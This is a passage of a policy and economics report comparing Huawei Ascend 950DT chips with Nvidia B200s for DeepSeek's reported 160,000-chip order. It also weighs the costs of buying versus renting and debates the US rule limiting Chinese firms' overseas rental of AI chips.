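|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 4,500 | Up to 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | About 1,000 | 144 GB or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |

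Epoch AI points out that Huawei's 950DT is only about half as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory speed is between the H100's and the H200's. Its links to other chips are slightly faster than the B200's, because Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining more of them together.

Some 950DT chips will be weaker than the table suggests. According to supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's summary of Huawei's technical white paper, the chip comes in versions with 36, 32 or 28 processor cores, and the 36-core version does 1,034 trillion operations per second. Chipmakers often switch off a few faulty cores so they can still sell the chip. Huawei's figures for the 950PR, which uses the same processor, suggest that a 28-core 950DT would do about 800 trillion.

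The 96 GB version has the same memory speed as the 144 GB one, but it holds less of a model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would need at least 12 of the larger chips or 17 of the smaller ones, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB. The reports about DeepSeek's order don't specify which version.

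#### The SuperPoD

Huawei's largest system for the 950DT, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 of the chips. Xu says it fills 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square meters. Together the chips do about 8 million trillion FP8 operations per second. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks does about 5,000 trillion, slightly more than an ordinary B200, so about 23 of those racks can match the Huawei system.

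Xu said the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of NVL144, a rack that Nvidia planned for late 2026, but 56.8 times as many processors. Nvidia counted each Rubin chip as two processors at the time because it contains two large pieces of silicon. Huawei's comparison therefore implies that one Rubin chip does as much arithmetic as about 17 950DTs.

### DeepSeek's order in Nvidia terms

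The conversion for arithmetic is

160,000 chips × 1,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 4,500 trillion ≈ 36,000 B200s.

For memory bandwidth, it is

160,000 chips × 4 TB/s ÷ 8 TB/s = 80,000 B200s.

| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs equal about | By FP8 performance | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 81,000 | 191,000 |
| Nvidia H200s | 81,000 | 133,000 |
| Nvidia B200s | 36,000 | 80,000 |

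The 81,000 H100s are slightly more than the 78,000 implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's own site at Horinger. If DeepSeek got only the 28-core version, its chips would match about 29,000 B200s in arithmetic, but the result for memory would stay the same.

The largest rental contracts on public record, Datasection's for Osaka and Sydney, were originally for 15,000 B200s. DeepSeek's order would have 2.4 times the arithmetic performance of those B200s and 5.3 times their memory bandwidth. A company would need 67,500 950DTs to match the B200s' arithmetic performance and 30,000 to match their memory bandwidth.

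ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips at Aolani Cloud in Malaysia would do about as much arithmetic as DeepSeek's entire order, and would need a little over 60 megawatts of electricity compared with about 280. But DeepSeek's order would have more than twice the memory bandwidth.

### Why memory speed matters for inference

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's question and any documents that come with it. In the second, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time.

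V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token. At one byte per weight, the chips have to read 49 GB from memory to write each token. They also do about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, or about 98 billion in total. The table shows how long one chip would need for each task if the whole model fit on it.

| Chip | Reading the weights | Doing the arithmetic |
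|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 12 milliseconds | 0.10 milliseconds |
| B200 | 6 milliseconds | 0.02 milliseconds |

With only one user, either chip's arithmetic units would be idle about 99% of the time. The B200 would generate text twice as fast as the 950DT because its memory is twice as fast, and its 4.5-fold advantage in arithmetic would make almost no difference.

Operators serve many users at once to waste less of the chips' arithmetic capacity. The chips read each weight once and use it for the next token of every user in the batch. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading when about 125 tokens share each weight on a 950DT, or about 280 on a B200.

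V4-Pro needs much larger batches because it sends each token to only six of the 384 experts in a layer. For the average expert to get 125 tokens, the 950DTs would have to process 125 × 384 ÷ 6 = 8,000 tokens together. B200s would need about 18,000. A busy service may reach batches that large, and then arithmetic speed starts to matter more. But for every token, the chips also have to read the stored record of that user's conversation. Users can't share those reads, so larger batches never remove the memory limit completely.

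In prefill, by contrast, the chips can process thousands of tokens of a question together. They use each weight many times after reading it, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this stage runs. The 36,000 figure is the better guide for prefill and for most of training.

A real service does both prefill and decode. If a B200 would spend half its time on each, a 950DT would take 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.25 times as long for the same requests. DeepSeek's order would then do the work of about 49,000 B200s. The number would be closer to 80,000 for a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions, and closer to 36,000 for a service that summarizes long documents.

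Huawei designed a separate chip for prefill, the 950PR. It has the same processor as the 950DT but reads from memory at only 1.6 TB per second, according to Epoch AI. If DeepSeek also bought 950PRs for prefill, it could use the 950DTs only for decode, where they compare best with Nvidia's chips.

### What the peak figures leave out

A chip's peak figure is the speed it would reach if it never had to wait for anything, and peak figures aren't always comparable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) puts a planned cluster of 524,288 950DTs at 1 zettaflop (a billion trillion operations per second) and an Oracle cluster of 131,072 B200s at 2.4 zettaflops, both for 4-bit arithmetic. But the Oracle figure works out to about 18,000 trillion operations per second for each B200, twice what the chip normally does.

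Nvidia gets the higher number by assuming "sparsity", meaning that half the numbers in a grid are zeros the chip can skip. Few large models are built that way. Without sparsity, the Oracle cluster does about 1.2 zettaflops, so the two clusters would be nearly equal in speed, although Huawei's would have four times as many chips.

The size of the gap also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's figure that Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT is for 4-bit numbers, with which the B300 does 13,500 trillion operations per second and the 950DT does 2,000. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about as fast as the B200, so it is closer to 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT. A developer that can do most of its arithmetic in 4 bits without making the model worse therefore gains more from renting B300s than the 8-bit comparison suggests.

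#### Software and networks

Software can make a bigger difference than either format. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one of Nvidia's GB300 racks produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's, so Huawei's chips will probably reach a smaller share of their rated performance. DeepSeek has written its own serving software for Ascend chips and may lose less performance than most other buyers.

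The number of chips in a SuperPoD is a poor guide to how well they work together. In one of Nvidia's racks, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at once. Traffic between racks is about nine times slower, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack.

Huawei's SuperPoD has 8,192 chips, with 64 to a cabinet, 16 cabinets to a group and eight groups in all. Nearby chips have fast connections, but distant ones share links that may become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows the system down. The slowdown probably matters least for a model like V4-Pro if the software can keep most of the traffic from the model's experts between nearby chips.

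Breakdowns reduce performance further, especially in training. Huawei Cloud says its Ascend 950 service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). These are design goals, and 40 days is shorter than the two to three months V4-Pro probably took to train.

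So 36,000 and 80,000 B200s are both likely too high. No public test has compared a large 950DT cluster with a B200 cluster running the same model. That would be the best way to find out how much too high they are.

### What DeepSeek would pay to buy and run the chips

The best public figure for the 950DT's price comes from Reuters, which reported on 10 September 2026 that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a card with one chip. That was 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, depending on the contract. At this price, 160,000 cards would cost about $6 billion.

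Earlier estimates were much lower. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) valued the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip, four days before the Reuters report. Epoch AI assumed about $20,000 per chip because it had no authoritative price. A customer as large as DeepSeek might get a discount, so a reasonable range is $20,000 to $37,255 per chip, or $3.2 billion to $6 billion for the order. The price could rise further if memory stays scarce.

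Memory seems to account for most of the 950DT's price. The 950PR has the same processor but cheaper memory, and it sells for a little over 80,000 yuan, about a third as much.

Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar if the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. At the higher price Reuters reported for the 950DT, it provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

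But Chinese companies can't normally buy a B300 for $40,000. In October, sellers in mainland China were asking about 750,000 yuan per chip for an H200 server and at least 2.5 million for a Blackwell server. A 950DT at 250,000 yuan gives a buyer in China more arithmetic and memory bandwidth for the money than either, even after adding the cost of the rest of the server. Nvidia's chips are better value only for a company that can use them abroad.

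#### The building and the electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a planned building at Horinger with about 76,000 950DTs will cost $5.1 billion, or $67,000 per chip. This includes the building, cooling, servers and network. At the same cost per chip, the total for 160,000 chips would be $10.7 billion.

This estimate is rough because Epoch AI seems to have applied a general cost per megawatt instead of adding up Huawei's prices. Its figures for Horinger and for VNET's campus in Ulanqab both work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, although it thinks the sites use different chips. If the chip itself makes up $37,255 of the $67,000, everything else costs about $30,000 per chip. With chips at $20,000 each and the other costs unchanged, the total for 160,000 chips would be about $8 billion.

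Electricity adds little to the cost. At 280 megawatts, the chips would use about 7.4 billion kilowatt-hours in three years, which would cost roughly $0.4 billion at Ulanqab's prices, including cooling. DeepSeek would therefore pay $8.4 billion to $11.1 billion to buy the chips, build a data center for them and run them for three years, not counting staff, repairs and interest.

### What the same computing power would cost to rent

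Datasection's original contract for Osaka, signed in July 2025, came to about $3.10 per B200 per hour. Over three years, or 26,280 hours, that is about $81,000 per chip.

A company signing a contract now would probably pay more. The hourly price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April on an index run by Ornn, a marketplace for computing power (Tunguz, 2026). From May to November, spot prices rose another 28%, according to data from the research firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Over the same period, prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts.

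Current prices differ a lot between sources. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median of $5.45 an hour in November for the newest chips. That group includes the B200 and B300 but also cheaper products such as a gaming card, so a typical B200 may cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 on 28 November. That is hard to reconcile with the other data, since a 28% rise from the April price would give only about $6.30.

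A three-year contract usually costs less per hour than renting on demand, so the table uses a range of $3.10 to $5.45. A Chinese tenant might have to pay more, because its operator now risks losing a license.

| | To match the arithmetic of 160,000 950DTs | To match their memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| B200s needed | 36,000 | 80,000 |
| Three years' rent at $3.10 an hour | $2.9 billion | $6.5 billion |
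| Three years' rent at $5.45 an hour | $5.2 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Buying and running 160,000 950DTs for three years | $8.4 billion to $11.1 billion | $8.4 billion to $11.1 billion |

Renting is much cheaper for arithmetic, even at the higher price, but either route could be cheaper for memory bandwidth because the cost ranges overlap. But at $9.52 an hour, 36,000 B200s would cost $9 billion, and renting would no longer be clearly cheaper even for arithmetic.

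#### What is left after three years

A buyer still owns the chips and the building after a tenant's lease would have ended. If DeepSeek used the Huawei chips for five years, its total cost would be $2.50 to $3.25 per hour for memory bandwidth equal to a B200's. That is about the same as Datasection's 2025 rental price and well below the other rental price of $5.45. DeepSeek would pay $5.50 to $7.20 per hour for arithmetic equal to a B200's, which is still more than either rental price.

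Five years may be a realistic life for a chip, because older chips have held their value during the shortage. One-year rents for the H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The price of Huawei's older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 in September, Reuters reports. If supply caught up with demand, owners of old chips could lose a lot of money, while renters could let their leases expire.

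The comparison also makes buying look slightly cheaper than it is. Rent normally covers the operator's technicians, repairs and interest, while a buyer pays for these separately. Interest alone could exceed the electricity bill, since a loan of $8 billion at 4% costs $320 million a year.

### How long does each route take?

A company can sometimes rent a few servers within minutes, but large clusters are much harder to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares looking for one to "trying to buy drugs". In June, 中财网 cited research showing that operators had sold out of on-demand capacity.

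If no suitable cluster exists, the operator has to buy new chips. The same research put the wait for 1,000 of Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) at 12 to 15 months. Datasection got its first servers within weeks of signing in July 2025, but more than a year later neither of the clusters it had announced was fully operating. So a large new lease can take as long as a Huawei order, and most such leases now also need a US license.

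DeepSeek may have to wait more than a year for its chips, and it doesn't expect to open the first part of its campus before late 2027. Other customers already have the chip in small numbers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, describes two clusters, one that opened in Shanghai in September with room for up to 1,024 chips and another that opened in the southern port of Shantou in November. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan. Even if all of that went on chips, it would buy no more than 4,000 at the price Reuters reported.

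A company can also rent Huawei's chips. Huawei Cloud has rented out Ascend 950 clusters in China since 30 September and to customers abroad since 30 November, according to TechNode. The customer doesn't have to pay for a building or wait for it to be built, but the rented chips come from the same limited supply as the ones Huawei sells. A startup that lost its Nvidia capacity abroad would probably find renting easier than buying thousands of cards.

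#### The next generation

Huawei should have a better chip than the 950DT by the time DeepSeek's campus opens. It plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Lockwood notes that this is three quarters earlier than originally planned. Xu said in 2025 that the 960 generation would have twice the 950's computing power, memory and memory bandwidth.

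If the 960DT performs that well, 80,000 of them would do the work of 160,000 950DTs in much less space. But each 960DT has twice as much memory, so the total amount of memory needed would be the same. Switching to the new chip would therefore do little to ease Huawei's main shortage, and DeepSeek has good reason to take 950DTs when it can get them.

Tenants have a similar problem, since a three-year lease for B200s signed in late 2026 will run until late 2029.

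### Money, law and control

| | Renting Nvidia chips abroad | Buying Huawei chips for use in China |
|---|---|---|
| Money up front | About $15,000 to $22,000 per chip in Datasection's Sydney deal | About $50,000 to $67,000 per chip, including the building |
| US rules | License needed above about 333 B200s | No license to rent or own, but US limits on memory reduce supply |
| Main supplier risk | The operator loses its license, money or Nvidia supply | Huawei delivers late or raises prices |
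| Data on users in China | Hard to send abroad | Can stay in China |
| Who controls the machines | A foreign operator | The company itself |
| Flexibility | Can leave when the lease ends | Can keep, resell or replace the chips |

The difference in upfront cost is even larger than the table shows, because replacing each B200 takes two to four and a half 950DTs. On Datasection's terms, a tenant would pay between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion in advance to rent 36,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, which has raised about $23 billion, would need $8 billion or more to get about the same amount of arithmetic from 950DTs. Few other Chinese startups could raise that much money.

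A long lease is also a debt, however, because a startup would still owe the rent if its model failed. A startup that owned 950DTs it no longer wanted could probably sell them at a good price as long as chips are scarce.

US law can interrupt a rental at any time, and even a tenant with a valid contract can lose its chips if the operator doesn't get a license. The US government can't easily shut down a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips, but it has tried to discourage their use. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend 910 chips without its permission might break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning matters little to a company that does all its business in China, but more to ByteDance, which has staff and customers in the United States.

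If DeepSeek relied on Huawei, it would also depend on a single seller that has more orders than it can fill. Huawei raised its prices by 20% to 50% in two months, which gives an idea of its power over buyers. Datasection's customer negotiated a fixed fee that protects it from such increases for three years, as long as the operator stays in business.

Controlling the machines matters most to companies that keep their models secret. A rented cluster holds a copy of the model's weights throughout training, in a building staffed by someone else's technicians. The tenant can encrypt its files and check who logs in, but the chips have to process the weights unencrypted unless both sides set up special protections. DeepSeek has less to lose from a leak because it publishes its weights anyway.

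### Companies that use both

ByteDance rents Nvidia chips from Aolani Cloud and reportedly from Oracle in Malaysia, and it also buys AI chips from Chinese suppliers. Huawei is the largest of these, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, three people told Reuters. Iluvatar doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and diverted some that it had meant to keep for itself.

In March 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba were planning to order Huawei's 950PR chip after tests went well, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Huawei designed the chip for prefill and recommender systems, which need a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. It suits ByteDance's video apps and Alibaba's online shops, so both companies can use it even if they do all their training on Nvidia hardware.

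Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance uses VNET's campus in Ulanqab. If so, ByteDance probably already has a very large Huawei cluster in China, more powerful on paper than the Nvidia cluster planned at Aolani. Even if not, there is good evidence that ByteDance both rents Nvidia chips abroad and buys Huawei's.

Alibaba reportedly trains its Qwen models in Southeast Asia and has used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed. DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US officials believe were at a data center in Inner Mongolia, and it uses Huawei chips to serve some of its models. It is not known whether DeepSeek has ever rented chips abroad.

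This division of work makes sense given the prices. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, and three years of arithmetic costs far less on rented B200s than on 950DTs. Decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, for which the price difference is small and may favor Huawei if the chips last five years. A company with access to both can train abroad and run the finished model in China on chips that aren't subject to American licensing.

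The model then has to run well on a second kind of chip. Huawei's 950 generation helps because it can calculate directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, as Nvidia's newest chips do. According to Epoch AI, the new chip also runs programs in a way that resembles the one Nvidia's software uses, which should make code easier to adapt. Engineers still have to tune the model for each chip and check that it gives equally good answers on both.

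The two routes can serve different customers. ByteDance wanted the Aolani cluster partly to serve users outside China. A data center in Inner Mongolia would answer them more slowly, and their countries may restrict sending their data to China. The Shantou cluster is an attempt to serve such users from China anyway, with Huawei chips. It is next to a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables, according to ServerNews. Foreign users' requests travel over the cables to the chips in China, and the answers return the same way.

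## Would ending overseas rental slow Chinese AI or strengthen Huawei?

Ending overseas rental would probably both slow Chinese AI and strengthen Huawei. Chinese developers would lose computing power that Huawei is unlikely to replace before 2029, and their engineers would have more reason to write software for Huawei's chips. The slowdown would come first. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so it wouldn't sell many more chips initially.

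The November 2026 rule requires licenses and doesn't ban rentals, so its effect depends partly on how many licenses BIS grants.

### The case for closing the route

Supporters of controls think it makes no sense to stop Tencent from buying a B200 while letting it rent thousands. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act in the House, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, Tan writes. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in support of the November rule that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

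In a February 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), four advocates of the bill, including Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Senate leaders to pass it. They argue that Chinese companies can't get enough computing power at home and use rentals to fill the gap. As evidence of the shortage, they quote a Tencent cloud executive who called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI.

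Their main example of a rental is Tencent's reported access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection. This example is weaker than it looked in February, because neither of the two clusters was fully running six months later. They also cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations, used restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

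Moonshot is a better example. It got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centers outside China, and this was vital for training Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. Moonshot has since scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the rental prices of the past two years, $150 million would have rented roughly 1,000 to 1,800 B200s for three years.

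The letter also makes a military argument. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of AI contracts from the Chinese military and found that close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. But the contracts don't show that any of the AI came from a rented cluster. Supporters can reply that a finished model is easy to copy, so it is too late to withhold the chips by the time anyone proves a military use.

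### How long a delay?

ChinaTalk's central estimates imply that rented chips provide about 36% of Chinese firms' computing power. Suppose that the total would otherwise double every year. Losing all the rented chips would then set Chinese firms back by

log₂(1 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 0.64 years,

or about eight months. If they lost only half of the rented chips, the delay would be between three and four months. It would be longer if rentals would have grown faster than the rest.

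This is an average across everything companies do with their chips. The loss would affect training most, because they use rented chips mainly for training. But a single training run needs only a small share of the supply. Matching V4-Pro's training cluster would take 10,000 to 13,000 950DTs, perhaps a twentieth of what Huawei makes this year. A developer whose software ran well on Huawei's chips could keep releasing large models, but it would have fewer chips left for experiments and for serving customers.

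In October, DeepSeek's researchers thought the American lead could grow to nine months, from about three to six. They were discussing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun policing it much more aggressively in September. Parekh presents the forecast alongside the chip restrictions, so readers may mistake it for an estimate of the rule's effect.

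The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* covers the two crackdowns together, which makes sense because the companies face both at once. For the same reason, if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, nobody will be able to say with confidence how much of the gap came from the lost rentals.

### Could Huawei replace the rented chips?

Huawei has announced when its next chips will come out, but not how many it will make, so a forecast has to start from this year's output of perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 950DTs.

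The two estimates put overseas rental at about 0.7 million and 1 million H100-equivalents. Matching that arithmetic speed would take 1.3 million to 2 million of Huawei's 950DTs. The table shows the effect of different growth rates, assuming Huawei makes 250,000 950DTs in 2026.

| Yearly growth in output | 950DTs made in 2027 and 2028 | Share of the rented arithmetic they could replace |
|---|---|---|
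| None | 500,000 | 25% to 38% |
| 50% | 940,000 | 46% to 71% |
| 100% | 1,500,000 | 74% to 113% |

Even if Huawei doubled its output twice, it could replace all the rentals by the end of 2028 only if the lower estimate of their size were correct and every new chip went to replacing them. Other buyers are already waiting, including DeepSeek, which wants at least 160,000 chips.

Replacing the rented chips would be easier for inference than for training, because inference depends more on memory bandwidth. If most of the rented chips are Blackwells, 600,000 to 900,000 Huawei 950DTs would match their combined bandwidth. Huawei could supply more than half of those 950DTs by the end of 2028 even if its output didn't grow.

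The faster 960DT needs twice as much memory, so it won't help much while memory is scarce. A second chip in the series, the 960PR, isn't due until the third quarter of 2027, according to Reuters. Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power this year as Huawei's.

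Other Chinese companies make AI chips, including Alibaba, whose chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). But ChinaTalk estimated that all the Chinese-made chips in use amount to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than its central estimate for rentals. To replace the rentals, Chinese chipmakers would have to supply roughly as much computing power as they have installed so far, on top of meeting existing demand.

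The market-share forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* doesn't show whether China will have enough chips. Chinese chips could take 90% of the market simply because Nvidia sells almost nothing there.

#### Ways around the rule

Supporters have good evidence for their claim about Huawei's supply, at least for 2027. It is less certain that Chinese firms will lose most of the rented chips, because some operators may get licenses. Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

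Smuggling may be a bigger gap in export controls than overseas rental. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is between one and two million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips, well above the estimates of ChinaTalk (about 450,000) and Epoch AI (about 660,000).

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts imports by where they were made, so its figure includes Taiwanese servers that arrive through a third country, which Taiwan records as exports to that country. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Many of them probably contain AI chips, since Datasection pays about $417,000 for a server with eight B300s.

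The cited trade figures total at least $11 billion in 2026, enough to buy about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. This is stronger evidence for large-scale smuggling than for the full 1.5 gigawatts, and some of the servers may contain chips that China can legally import. If the 1.5-gigawatt figure is right, rentals make up closer to a quarter than a third of Chinese firms' computing power, and ending them would hurt those firms less.

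### Does renting keep Chinese firms on American technology?

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, called DeepSeek running on Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web. He thinks export controls risk moving Chinese AI software onto Chinese hardware.

Ending overseas rental could strengthen Huawei, as Nvidia argues, though Nvidia also has an interest in selling chips. A Chinese engineer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, just as an engineer in California does. The resulting tools and experience make Nvidia's chips more useful to other customers. If Chinese engineers have to switch to Huawei's chips, their work will make those chips more useful instead, and foreign buyers may eventually want them too.

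Opponents of a ban also say that it sends Chinese companies' money to Huawei. This seems to be the weaker part of their case for now, because Huawei's customers had plenty of money before the rule but couldn't get enough chips. Chan reports that Alibaba's capital spending in the July to September quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, enough to buy about 200,000 950DT chips at the price Reuters gave, or close to a year's output. Extra demand may let Huawei raise its prices again and invest more, but money alone doesn't quickly fix a shortage of memory.

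Adapting software, by contrast, takes only a fairly small number of chips. If a team publishes its adapted programs, as DeepSeek has, every other Huawei customer can use them.

Supporters of the ban can reply that China would turn to its own chips anyway. Beijing was already holding back imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license. The experts in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the new restrictions limit access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more incentive to develop its own. Beijing already had a lot of incentive, so the restrictions may add little.

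Still, Beijing's pressure to use domestic chips has worked better for inference than for training. A company with a rented cluster abroad could please officials by running its models on Huawei's chips at home, while putting off the harder job of training on them. Without the cluster, it would have to train on Huawei's chips or train less. So the rule could speed up the development of Huawei's training software, where Nvidia's lead has been hardest to close.

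Wessner (2026) thinks in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. On this view, a delay of several months is worthwhile only if the United States uses the time well.

### DeepSeek chose Huawei before the rule

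DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to buy at least 160,000 Huawei chips for Inner Mongolia, and both sides can cite the plan. Huang's supporters can argue that it looks a lot like the outcome he warned about. His opponents can reply that DeepSeek was already planning the purchase while renting Nvidia chips abroad was still legal.

The plan is therefore evidence against the claim that access to rentals keeps Chinese companies using American chips. It isn't decisive, because nobody has shown that DeepSeek rents chips abroad. The company may also have expected the US to block overseas rentals, since the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

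The plan better fits the idea that the earlier bans on selling chips to China pushed DeepSeek toward Huawei. DeepSeek was short of computing power and couldn't legally buy Blackwells for a data center in China. Beijing's preference for domestic chips would also push it toward Huawei, and the reports don't show which mattered more.

DeepSeek reportedly wants the 160,000 chips for inference, and it probably trained V4 on Nvidia hardware. So the order looks more like an addition to its Nvidia chips than a replacement for them. Its reported plan to train V5 on Ascend chips would be much closer to what Huang fears, but that report also came out on 3 November, before the rule.

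Supporters of controls can also cite the plan, because Huawei may need more than a year to deliver about as much computing power as ByteDance planned to rent from one operator in Malaysia.

### Bargaining power, intelligence and retaliation

Tan describes a disagreement about bargaining power. Supporters of restrictions say Beijing has less reason to bargain over chip exports if its companies can rent better chips abroad. Opponents say the United States "can pull this lever only once" and should save it until Chinese AI becomes more threatening.

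The objection applies more to a ban than to the November rule. Under the rule, BIS can approve or refuse each application, so the government can repeatedly loosen or tighten the restriction. But the threat of tightening it becomes less effective as Chinese companies adapt, because a company that has spent a year moving its training to Huawei chips has less reason to want a license for B200s.

Renting may also help American intelligence agencies. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but they technically could.

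This benefit depends on who owns the cluster. It could be large when ByteDance rents chips from Oracle, an American company, but the same law gives the U.S. government much less access to a Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur operator. Tan also thinks Chinese firms probably prefer data centers outside the United States because Washington can collect less intelligence there. The tenants Washington would most like to watch are therefore the least likely to rent from an American company.

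The risk of Chinese retaliation is more concrete. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, and China responded with broad restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce. Tan writes that China still makes 93% of the world's magnets and that the US defense industry needs them.

President Trump seemed aware of the risk when the rule came out. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Trump left the same day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping, but his administration issued the rule anyway, apparently judging the risk acceptable.

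### The cost to American suppliers and host countries

The rule has already disrupted sales. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship existing orders, and that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026).

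American suppliers may recover much of the lost business, because some of it is only delayed and American companies are competing for the same chips. The losses would be more serious if demand for AI chips fell and Nvidia needed its Chinese customers back.

Operators and host countries have fewer options than Nvidia, which can send a server to Texas instead of Johor. A Malaysian operator can't move its data center. It might find other tenants, but it would still need US licenses to buy new chips for them.

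Tan warns that having to check customers could push foreign operators toward Chinese chips. Chinese suppliers have very few to export in the near term, but the risk grows with time because forecasters expect Southeast Asia's colocation market to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If Huawei solves its memory shortage in that period, operators who remember the halted shipments may be willing to buy its chips.

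### Renting with conditions

The government could allow rentals with customer checks, reports or limits on size, rather than leaving access open or banning it. The November rule already uses all three to some extent, so much of the argument is about how strict they should be.

#### Checks and reports

Almost everyone wants operators to check who their customers are, though for different reasons. In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill and wants these checks to enforce a ban on access by America's adversaries. Tan proposes strict checks on companies on the US trade blacklist and their affiliates, with audits once a tenant rents more than a certain amount of computing power.

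Chinese firms could use shell companies to get around a ban on overseas rental. Alibaba reportedly rented from Megaspeed through a Singapore company. A tenant can also divide its work among several operators so that none of them sees the total, and an operator that earns most of its money from one tenant has little reason to investigate it. Tan notes that government auditors have found BIS already stretched by its work on physical exports.

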